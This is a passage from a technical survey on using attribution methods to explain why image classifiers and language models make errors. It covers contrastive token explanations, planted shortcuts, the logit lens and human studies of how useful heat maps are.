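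*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) turns this into a routine for language models that sort texts into categories. The routine covers three patterns: categories the model assigns too often, categories it assigns too rarely, and pairs it confuses in both directions. For each pattern, reviewers read five affected texts, or up to ten if the cause remains unclear. They compare each text with the written category definitions, the reference label and the model's answer, then decide whether the model, the label or something else is at fault. They treat any reasons the model gave for its answer only as supplementary information.

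Attributions can be pooled in the same way. Visser and colleagues, whose method explains the difference between two logits in terms of visual concepts, define two averages over a group of n images:

mean signed importance = (1/n) Σ_x A_i(x)

mean absolute importance = (1/n) Σ_x |A_i(x)|

Here A_i(x) is concept i's contribution to one class's lead over the other in image x. The group can be just the confused images. If a concept adds 1 to the goose's lead in half of them and subtracts 1 in the other half, its signed average is 0 and its absolute average is 1. The concept matters a great deal in each image but doesn't explain why the errors go in one direction, whereas a concept with a signed average near +1 could.

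Comparing misclassified examples with correctly classified ones helps to separate the concepts that cause an error from those that are present either way. In the duck example, the classifier labels a photo of a duck with its bill showing correctly if the head is green and there is no grass, and incorrectly if there is grass. Grass therefore has a large average value among the errors and none among the correct answers. A concept with the same average in both groups would not explain the confusion, however large its values were.

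The removal step can also be applied to the whole group, to count how many errors disappear without the suspected feature. The test should include photos that the classifier got right, because hiding the grass may also make it mislabel some geese as ducks.

### Why the model learned it

Even a diagnosis that passes the removal test doesn't show why the classifier learned the association. An attribution depends only on the trained model, the input and the settings of the method, so two training histories that produced the same weights would also produce the same attributions. The classifier's weight of 1.5 between grass and "goose" could come from a training set in which most geese stand on lawns, from ducks on lawns mislabelled as "goose", or from chance in a small sample. These causes need different repairs, and the duck photo can't show which one applies.

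Answering that question requires evidence about the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) identifies the training images that did most to cause a misclassification, and the regions of those images that mattered. When a model mistakes class A for class B, those images are often labelled B. In a test on CIFAR-10, inserting the top-ranked 20% of a training image lowered the test image's loss by 0.078, while inserting a random 20% raised it by 0.083. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that answers questions about pictures, comparing one right and one wrong answer. The influential training examples for the wrong answer centred on striking visual evidence associated with that answer.

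Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photos of each from an image search. It did well on other photos from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy in a later test, where it labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles.

The source of this behavior could not be found from the maps, but it was visible in the training photos, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added photos of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of photos per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

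## Wrong tokens in language models

Language models make a classification every time they write a token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) points out that any attribution method for classifiers can therefore explain the choice of a token. The input features are all the preceding tokens, and a wrong token is a misclassification among tens of thousands of classes.

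Unlike a labelled photo, a sentence usually has many correct continuations. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. This is the "duck" and "mallard" problem on a much larger scale. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), such competition can't change the result of a multiple-choice question if the strings outside the listed answers have less total probability than the gap between the top two answers.

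When there is no single true class, the person diagnosing the error has to choose which token to treat as correct. They also have to choose which token to explain, because the visible mistake may result from something the model wrote earlier.

### Where the error begins

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, looked for the point in a wrong solution to a maths problem after which the model could rarely still reach the right answer. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model continue each solution 64 times from every token. The critical token was the first from which no continuation reached the right answer, provided that fewer than 5% did from any later token. In one solution it was the word "owed", and replacing it with a word such as "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

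In 65 of 100 wrong solutions to grade-school problems and 87 of 100 wrong solutions to harder ones, the critical token differed from the one that human annotators marked as the error. For the harder problems, the critical token came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, look for tokens at which the chance of success drops suddenly, even if not to zero. In one example, a model factorised 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, with a 7 in place of a 3, and most continuations after that 7 were wrong. On grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached a correct answer 60% of the time when restarted just before the first such token, and 23% of the time when restarted just after it. Some solutions recovered by themselves. In one, the chance of success fell twice, to 0.16, then rose to 0.80 once the model had written "But wait" and begun to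 correct its arithmetic. Neither drop occurred at the arithmetic mistake.

A wrong token is not always the class the model predicted. Language models often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an answer can include a token that the model did not score highest. Of the tokens where the chance of success dropped suddenly, 53% were lower-scoring picks like this for Llama-3.1-8B and 18% for Qwen3-8B. In these cases it makes no sense to ask why the model scored the wrong token highest.

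### One token rather than another

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced the contrastive explanation of tokens. In its main example, the language model GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Input times gradient usually gives the most weight to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over other such verbs. With "crying" as the foil, the contrastive explanation highlighted "dog", and with "walking" it highlighted "stop". The choice of a token depends on grammar, number, tense and meaning, and an ordinary explanation mixes the evidence for all of them.

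Yin and Neubig adapted three methods by replacing the logit of the chosen token t with its lead over a foil f, z_t − z_f. Two of the methods use gradients. The third erases one input token i at a time and computes

[z_t(x) − z_t(x without i)] − [z_f(x) − z_f(x without i)]

The rest of the vocabulary cancels out, as in any comparison of two classes.

They tested the explanations on sentences where a grammatical rule identifies the deciding word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". For GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive explanations generally agreed better with these rules than ordinary ones, which didn't always beat random scores. The advantage was usually larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

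They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two tokens GPT-2 had ranked higher. The table shows how often the students were right.

| Explanation shown | All cases | GPT-2 correct | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Input times gradient | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive input times gradient | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
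| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Making the explanations contrastive improved the students' overall accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students did little better than guessing, even with a contrastive explanation. They still rated contrastive erasure as useful in 65% of cases, compared with 47% for ordinary erasure, so the explanations seemed more helpful than they were.

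Yin and Neubig also used contrastive explanations to study particular mistakes. When GPT-2 wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, the explanation often pointed to a gender-neutral name, or to names and pronouns of the opposite gender earlier in the text.

### Failures on standard benchmarks

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) applied this approach to the failures of newer models on four benchmarks. It explains the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of an alternative that would have led to a correct answer, using AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Positive attributions indicate support for the wrong token, and negative ones indicate support for the alternative.

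| Benchmark | Task | Model that failed | Failures | Average input tokens | Failures with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with simulated apps | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

Four large language models read each failed answer and named the first token that took it off course. Human annotators then checked the cases where at least two of the four agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models agreed to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases, but named exactly the same token in only 56% to 74%.

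To find the alternative, they chose the highest-ranked of the failing model's ten most probable tokens at that position that would correct the answer. If there was none, they searched the top ten tokens of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. They kept a pair only if the substitution led to a correct answer and the wrong token's logit exceeded the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. The models always wrote their most probable token, so every wrong token was the predicted class.

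On all four benchmarks, the most common type of failure was giving too little weight to a relevant part of the input. In one IFEval task, the user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instruction didn't count strongly against the comma, as it should have and as it did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

In the other type of failure, which was especially common on EvalPlus and GAIA2, the model gave too much weight to something irrelevant. One coding task required a loop that started from the smaller of two numbers, a and b. The model started it from a, and the attribution pointed to an earlier "(a" in the text. Of 20 IFEval failures, 70% showed only the first type, 5% only the second and 25% both.

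When a heat map of the input did not explain a wrong token, Tan and colleagues traced how relevance moved between tokens from layer to layer. In one answer, the model should have written an opening double angle bracket next, but it wrote "First", a word from the instructions. Support for the bracket rose sharply at layer 16. Several later layers then added more support for "First", which ended 5.25 logits ahead.

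The results were weakest in mathematics. On the other three benchmarks, the heat map alone suggested a cause for most of the usable failures, but many of the MATH failures remained unexplained even after the layer-by-layer analysis. In one of these, the model had written "1.4" as the start of an approximation of 1.0175²⁰ and continued with 0 instead of 1. The model has to compute this digit rather than copy it from the input, so a map of the input tokens may reveal little. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons in such cases.

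These categories depend heavily on human judgement. Before two annotators discussed the definitions, their agreement on whether an analysis had explained the failure was only 47% to 71%, depending on the benchmark, and their agreement on the type of failure was 39% to 58%. After the discussion, these figures rose to 88% and 83% on EvalPlus.

A masking test gives evidence that doesn't depend on the annotators' interpretation. For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked input tokens one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, until the wrong token was no longer the model's top choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with another version of relevance propagation and 3.7 with plain gradients. The highest-ranked tokens clearly affect the choice, but the test counts any change of token as a success, even if the new token is also wrong. The published comparison also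 has no control that masks randomly chosen tokens. If the real problem is that the model gave too little weight to an instruction, masking the tokens that support the error may change the output without fixing the problem.

The larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the IFEval errors, and the attributions of the instruction words also shifted towards the correct alternative. Some shift in the total was inevitable, because the attributions explain a logit difference that had changed. The instructions' contribution to that shift is more informative, because a model could also have corrected the error by giving less weight to its own previous words.

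### What the selection leaves out

These findings describe only about 21% of the failures, since the shares in the table imply about 196 usable pairs out of 926 failures. An appendix suggests even fewer, because it lists 21 usable cases for IFEval, while the table implies 55. The most common reason for excluding a failure was that no single token could correct the answer. This removed 67% of failures on IFEval, 68% on GAIA2, 38% on MATH and 37% on EvalPlus. On EvalPlus, another 43% were excluded because the researchers couldn't identify a first wrong token.

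The selection favours failures that suit the method. If changing one token is enough to correct an answer, the model could usually do the rest of the task. Failures in which the model lacked the necessary knowledge, misunderstood the task or made many small errors are more likely to be excluded. The heat maps suggested a cause for most usable IFEval failures, but only a fifth of all IFEval failures were usable. The excluded failures may also have a different mix of types.

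Tan and colleagues checked whether the choice of alternative matters by trying three others for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive attributions stayed the same. This is reassuring about the pairs they used, but analyzing the excluded failures might have given different results.

All the failures also came from small models, and explanations may not carry over to larger ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions by removing one sentence at a time and measuring the change in log-odds. For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between their predictions but only 0.45 between their attributions, so two models can give the same answer for different reasons.

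The same sentence-removal method works on closed models if the provider reports log-probabilities for both tokens. These were available for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because no log-probabilities were available for them.

### The model's own earlier tokens

When a language model produces a wrong token, its input includes both the prompt and everything it has already written, so an attribution can assign much of the credit for that token to the model's own earlier words. Nguyen also measured how the attribution of a logit was divided among the parts of the input. On average, 29% went to the tokens the model had already generated, 25% to the user's question, 10% to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions, and 36% to tokens that mark the structure of the conversation.

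Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the attribution falls mostly on the preceding words of the summary. The attribution correctly shows which words helped to predict the next token, but concluding from it that the source document had nothing to do with the error is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Finding which part of the document led to the invented fact requires a different calculation.

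One solution is to hold the model's own words fixed. Integrated gradients can do this by giving the generated words the same values in the baseline as in the input, so only the prompt can receive attribution. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the ordinary attribution of "noir" falls largely on "Le chien est", but it falls mainly on "black" when those words are held fixed. In Nguyen's experiment, this change replaced nearly half of the top five prompt tokens. All these figures come from the same short answers as before, so they may differ for long texts.

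Holding the earlier words fixed shows only the prompt's direct effect on the current token. If a model misreads a name in a document, writes the wrong name and repeats it later, the document may have little direct effect on the repetition. Walker and Ewetz propose CAGE, which traces such indirect effects back to the prompt. It computes how much each generated token depends on every token before it and rescales these influences to add up to one. If the repeated name gets 0.8 of its influence from the first wrong name and 0.2 directly from the prompt, and the first wrong name depends entirely on one sentence in the document, CAGE assigns the 0.8 to that sentence.

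Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences. In 17 of 20 comparisons, it covered the relevant sentences better than adding up the direct effects did. But CAGE sets negative influences to zero, which is a serious drawback when diagnosing errors. With the comma as the target, it would discard any negative influence from the instruction not to use commas. A newer method, *DeltaTrace* (2026), masks the context, measures how the log-probability of the whole response changes, and divides that change into positive and negative contributions from the context tokens.

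### Dividing a probability among layers

One can also ask where in the network a wrong token became likely, rather than which input tokens led to it. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. The logit lens applies this final step to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives a probability for the token at each depth.

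Because the final matrix is linear, a logit is the sum of contributions from the layers, as long as the scaling factor in the normalisation stays fixed. Probabilities can't be split this way because softmax is nonlinear. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, which start with equal logits, and two layers each raise the first token's logit by 2. Its probability rises from 0.500 to 0.881 after the first layer and to 0.982 after the second. The layers contribute equally to the logit, but the first adds 0.381 to the probability and the second adds only 0.101.

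Duc Anh Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, divides the probability by applying integrated gradients to a path through the hidden states. The path starts at a baseline, here the average hidden state over the text, and passes through each chosen layer in turn. If f(h) is the token's probability according to the logit lens, then the share of layer L is the integral of the gradient of f from the previous chosen layer's hidden state to that of layer L:

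share of L = f(h_L) − f(h_previous)

Each share is therefore the difference between two successive logit-lens probabilities, so the program doesn't need to compute gradients. The shares sum to exactly the final probability minus the baseline probability, because the intermediate terms cancel.

In one example, Llama-3.2-1B answered a question about the capital of Vietnam. For the word "capital" in its answer, 0.96 of the probability had appeared by layer 12. For "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi", only 0.025 had appeared by layer 12, and layer 16 alone contributed 0.59. These figures depend on which layers the user selects. Layer 12 was the first one selected here, so its share includes the contributions of all earlier layers.

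IG-Lens measures when a probability becomes readable, which may differ from when the network computes it. An early layer could store information that only a later layer turns into a prediction, and IG-Lens would attribute the probability to the later layer. The paper proposes disabling layers to see whether those with large shares matter most, but it doesn't report such a test or analyse any wrong tokens. A diagnosis would need the shares for both the wrong token and a correct alternative, to show where the wrong one became more probable.

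The older logit methods are enough for comparing two tokens, because the layers' contributions add up to the difference between the two logits without involving softmax. IG-Lens is more useful when the rest of the vocabulary matters, for example when a correct token loses probability to several synonyms.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) applies the logit lens to errors made by an agent that operates websites and sometimes names page elements that don't exist. In failed attempts, the predictions in layers 21 to 27 converged on generic labels such as "Search", "Enter" and "Find", while in successful attempts the late layers converged on the correct tokens for the page. At layer 24 of the failed attempts, the top prediction was often the Chinese word for "search", which suggests that the model represented the general idea of searching instead of copying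 a label from the English page.

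## How well explanations reveal the cause of an error

Many of the diagnoses described so far are plausible but untested. The claim that an explanation shows why a classifier made a mistake has three parts: the explanation reflects the model, it identifies the cause of the error, and a person can use it to find that cause. Some of these can be true when others are false. A map of the duck logit reflects the model correctly when it gives the grass +0.5, but it doesn't show that the grass caused the error. A map contrasting goose with duck points to the grass, but someone looking at it might still think the classifier was reacting to the bird's feet.

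Deletion tests mainly check whether an explanation reflects the model. To check whether it identifies the cause of an error, researchers need to know the cause in advance, so they train classifiers with deliberate faults. Testing whether explanations help people requires experiments with human participants, and those have had the most disappointing results.

### Classifiers with planted shortcuts

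A shortcut is a feature that is correlated with a label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, like grass that mostly appears behind geese. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted shortcuts in pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the class in up to 95% of the training images. They tried to make the networks rely on the clothing, either by pushing the attributions towards it during training or by adding training images that showed only the clothing.

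Pushing the attributions towards the clothing raised the share that fell on it by up to 14 percentage points on average. But accuracy on test images with randomly assigned shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points, compared with up to 4.8 points for training on the clothing alone. A map that highlights the right object is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has stopped using a shortcut, especially if its developers trained it to produce such maps. Dembinsky and colleagues also measured reliance on the shortcut without maps. They took a network's accuracy on images that showed only the clothing and subtracted its accuracy on images that showed only the shortcut.

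The best-known success for attributions is a much smaller experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos, in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. They then showed the same photos with LIME explanations. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

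All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, and twelve had thought of snow before seeing any explanation. No control group looked at the photos a second time without explanations. The experiment shows that LIME can confirm a suspicion, or point out a conspicuous cue to people who know what a shortcut is.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 attribution methods on a similar fault. They pasted all the birds onto skies and all the dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

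The maps did put weight on the background, but how clearly they did so depends on the mask they are compared with. Their structural similarity (SSIM) to a mask covering the whole background ranged from 0.06 to 0.70. It rose to between 0.78 and 0.98 with a second mask, which the researchers weighted by the method's own map of the background without the animal. Two methods that scored below 0.1 on the plain mask scored 0.89 and 0.98 on the weighted one. Because the weighted mask uses the method's own map, the higher scores partly reflect how consistent a method is with itself.

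The maps were much less useful for detecting mislabelled training photos. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training photos and compared each mislabelled photo's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of the wrong labels.

They also asked 54 people to act as testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and to rate, from 1 to 5, whether each classifier was ready for sale. With maps from gradients or SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image), the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Participants firmly rejected classifiers trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong,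 rather than because of the maps.

### When nobody suspects the cue

The researchers in all these experiments knew which cue to look for, but someone investigating a real error often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes changed the prediction to the class trained with the cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

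The table shows average similarities for the hospital tag on X-rays of hands, where the task was to estimate the age of the bones.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and tag, faulty classifier | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Map and tag, sound classifier | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Maps of the two classifiers, no tag in the image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

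The maps marked the tag when the classifier relied on it but also, to a large extent, when the classifier ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better with the sound classifier (0.76) than with the faulty one (0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily blame it for an error it did not cause. Guided backpropagation matched the tag best but also raised the most false alarms, as expected from a method that largely redraws the image.

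The last row is for people who look only at images without the tag. A high value means the faulty classifier's maps look normal. Three methods have fairly low values, but two separately trained networks would differ somewhat anyway, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

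In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers told one group that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. They tested SmoothGrad maps, TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user specifies, and a display of the most influential training images. The table shows the median ratings of the faulty classifier, where 5 means "definitely" recommend.

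| Explanation | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV rejected the classifier. TCAV requires the user to name the concept, so it can't find a cue that nobody has thought of.

If someone suspects that a classifier relies on a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the cue and explaining the class associated with it. For the duck photo, that means explaining "goose". When a shortcut causes a misclassification, it usually supports the predicted class, so explaining only the true class could miss the shortcut.

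*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective*, proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on unknown cues and argues that some of them may be effective. Such a measure can show that the explanations of a faulty classifier contain a detectable difference, but not whether someone who has only that classifier would recognise the difference as a fault.

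### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some of these failures have a mathematical cause, though others might just mean that the methods need improvement. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that users can't reliably infer how a model responds to changes in a feature from a large family of attributions, including integrated gradients and Shapley values.

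Suppose the amount of grass in a photo ranges from 0 to 1, with 0.8 in this photo and none in the baseline. In one model, grass adds 1.25 times its amount to the goose's lead over the duck, so it contributes 1.0 for this photo. In another model, the contribution rises to 1.6 at a grass amount of 0.5 and then falls by 2 per unit, so it is also 1.0 at 0.8. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the grass +1.0 in both models, but slightly more grass would increase the goose's lead in the first model and reduce it in the second.

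The proof generalises this example. It uses completeness and a form of linearity, which requires that if a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. Together, these properties imply that the attribution equals the change in that curve between the baseline and the input. The curve can still have any shape near the input, because bending it elsewhere can produce any total change. Two models can therefore have the same attribution while behaving near the input in any two different ways.

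The theorem describes this as a test. A user looks at the attributions and decides between two hypotheses, for example that more grass helps the goose or that it hurts the goose. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model that fits. Whatever rule the user applies,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

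A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem also covers contrastive explanations, because the difference between two logits is itself a function of the input.

It depends on the assumptions that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks with ReLUs are flexible enough for the usual questions, but linear models are not, which is why the attributions of the duck classifier's logits describe its behaviour exactly.

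The theorem doesn't cover what happens when the grass changes all the way to its baseline value, because the first assumption requires the baseline to be outside the range. In both example models, removing all the grass reduces the goose's lead by exactly 1.0, as the attribution indicates. This match is not guaranteed in networks where features interact, but the removal step of a diagnosis measures the effect directly.

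The theorem also concerns the worst-case model, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of one-feature polynomials with random coefficients, the attribution and the slope differ in sign in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment.

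Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results have limited relevance to heat maps, because each feature was a single pixel that changed by at most a tenth of its range. People who read heat maps look at whole regions, and they usually want to know what would happen without those regions.

For extremely small changes, the plain gradient is reliable. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply running the model many times. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in a feature, the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε, and the feature can move by up to δ. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

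sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 runs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. For example, if grass and fences almost always appear together, one network may rely on the grass and an equally accurate one on the fences. A ranking that stays the same for both networks must be wrong about one of them or leave the two features unranked. An explanation of one network's error may therefore not apply to a retrained network, even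 if the retrained network makes the same mistake.

### Guessing the wrong label

If an explanation shows why a classifier made a mistake, it should help people work out what the mistake was. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested this by showing online workers photos that a network had misclassified, along with the true label. The workers had to pick out the network's incorrect label from five options, the other four of which were chosen at random. Some workers also saw five heat maps, made with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that looks for the smallest region sufficient for the prediction.

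The heat maps made people worse at the task. In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. Most of them had worked on photos both with and without maps, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter second experiment with 200 new photos and separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. The table breaks down the second experiment's results by what the researchers judged to be the cause of each error.

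| Likely cause | Photos | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network looked at only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| Network named another object in the photo | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| Classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| Network relied on the background or setting | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| Original label was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

The fourth row is the most discouraging, because errors caused by misleading backgrounds are the ones heat maps ought to reveal. It covers only 18 photos, but the first experiment found a similar gap (54% versus 75%). The small gains in the first two rows could be due to chance.

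The task has a weakness, though, because the four alternatives were random and common sense can often rule them out. Someone who knows that a network mistook a duck for something else can pick "goose" from a list that includes "teapot" and "airliner". A map can only distract from such an easy guess, and five maps can distract a good deal. The workers also never saw a map for the true class, so they couldn't compare it with the maps they did see. The experiment shows that these maps did not help people predict a mistake, and that adding them to a display can do harm.

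### Choosing among four explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) did show people the explanations of several classes. Its 19 studies, with 950 participants in total, tested two kinds of heat map and two methods that compare parts of an image with training examples. In the main task, participants saw one photo with explanations for four classes and had to choose the correct class. The explanations didn't name the classes, so that participants couldn't answer just by recognising the object. For the heat maps, participants also had to say which class they thought the model had predicted.

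The results for Grad-CAM with bird species are the most informative. Guessing would give 25%.

| Share of participants' answers that were right | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Which class did the model predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the model was wrong, people could often tell from the heat maps which class it had predicted, but not which class was correct. One would expect this from explanations that reflect the model. The map of the predicted class shows the evidence that led to the prediction, so it looks convincing even if the prediction is wrong, and nothing in the maps marks the true class. For ImageNet photos, accuracy fell slightly when participants were told the true label.

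In a second task, participants saw one prediction with its Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for relying on people's detailed ratings of vague qualities, which it argues are unreliable, and for hiding the activation values that the example-based methods use in their decisions. The Grad-CAM results don't depend on such ratings. The missing class names are a bigger problem for diagnosis. Without them, HIVE's participants couldn't ask, for example, whether the grass highlighted in a map for "goose" is a good reason to predict that class.

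### Learning to predict a classifier

People might benefit from explanations only after seeing a number of them. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. The classifier had misclassified half of the husky and wolf images in the first task and half of the fox images in the third task, so knowing the animals did not help participants predict its answers.

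The first task repeated the husky and wolf experiment with 242 people. In the second, 240 people tried to learn how a network distinguished two families of leaves. The third used ImageNet, where a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and 241 people tried to learn when it would choose each. The table shows accuracy in the last of the three rounds.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
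|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM helped a lot when the classifier relied on the background. This supports the original LIME result, with a better test and more people. For the foxes, none of the six attribution methods made a significant difference over all three rounds, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

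Colin and colleagues looked for a reason for the failure and found that explanations tended to be more useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more different. Snow looks nothing like grass, but the ears of one fox look much like those of another. As with the two birds whose crowns differ only in colour, highlighting the right region doesn't show people what about it matters. The complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure. Neither did a lack of faithfulness, since the methods that scored best on deletion tests weren't the most useful to people.

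This explanation is plausible, but it is based on three tasks that also differed in other ways. If it is right, contrastive maps alone would probably not have solved the problem. A map contrasting kit fox with red fox might have highlighted the ears more precisely without showing which of their features the network had used.

Explanations reveal the cause of an error more easily in text, because a highlighted word needs no further description. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it learned to rely on details such as email headers and authors' names. They showed LIME explanations to online workers with no training in machine learning and asked them to delete words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds of deleting and retraining, the classifiers did much better on web pages from a different source. Each round took a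 worker 3.6 minutes on average.

### Deciding with a classifier's help

People often have to decide whether to follow a classifier's recommendation. A good explanation should make them follow correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help are hard to interpret. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with an AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87.0%. People could improve a great deal just by agreeing with the AI more often, whether or not they understood its explanations.

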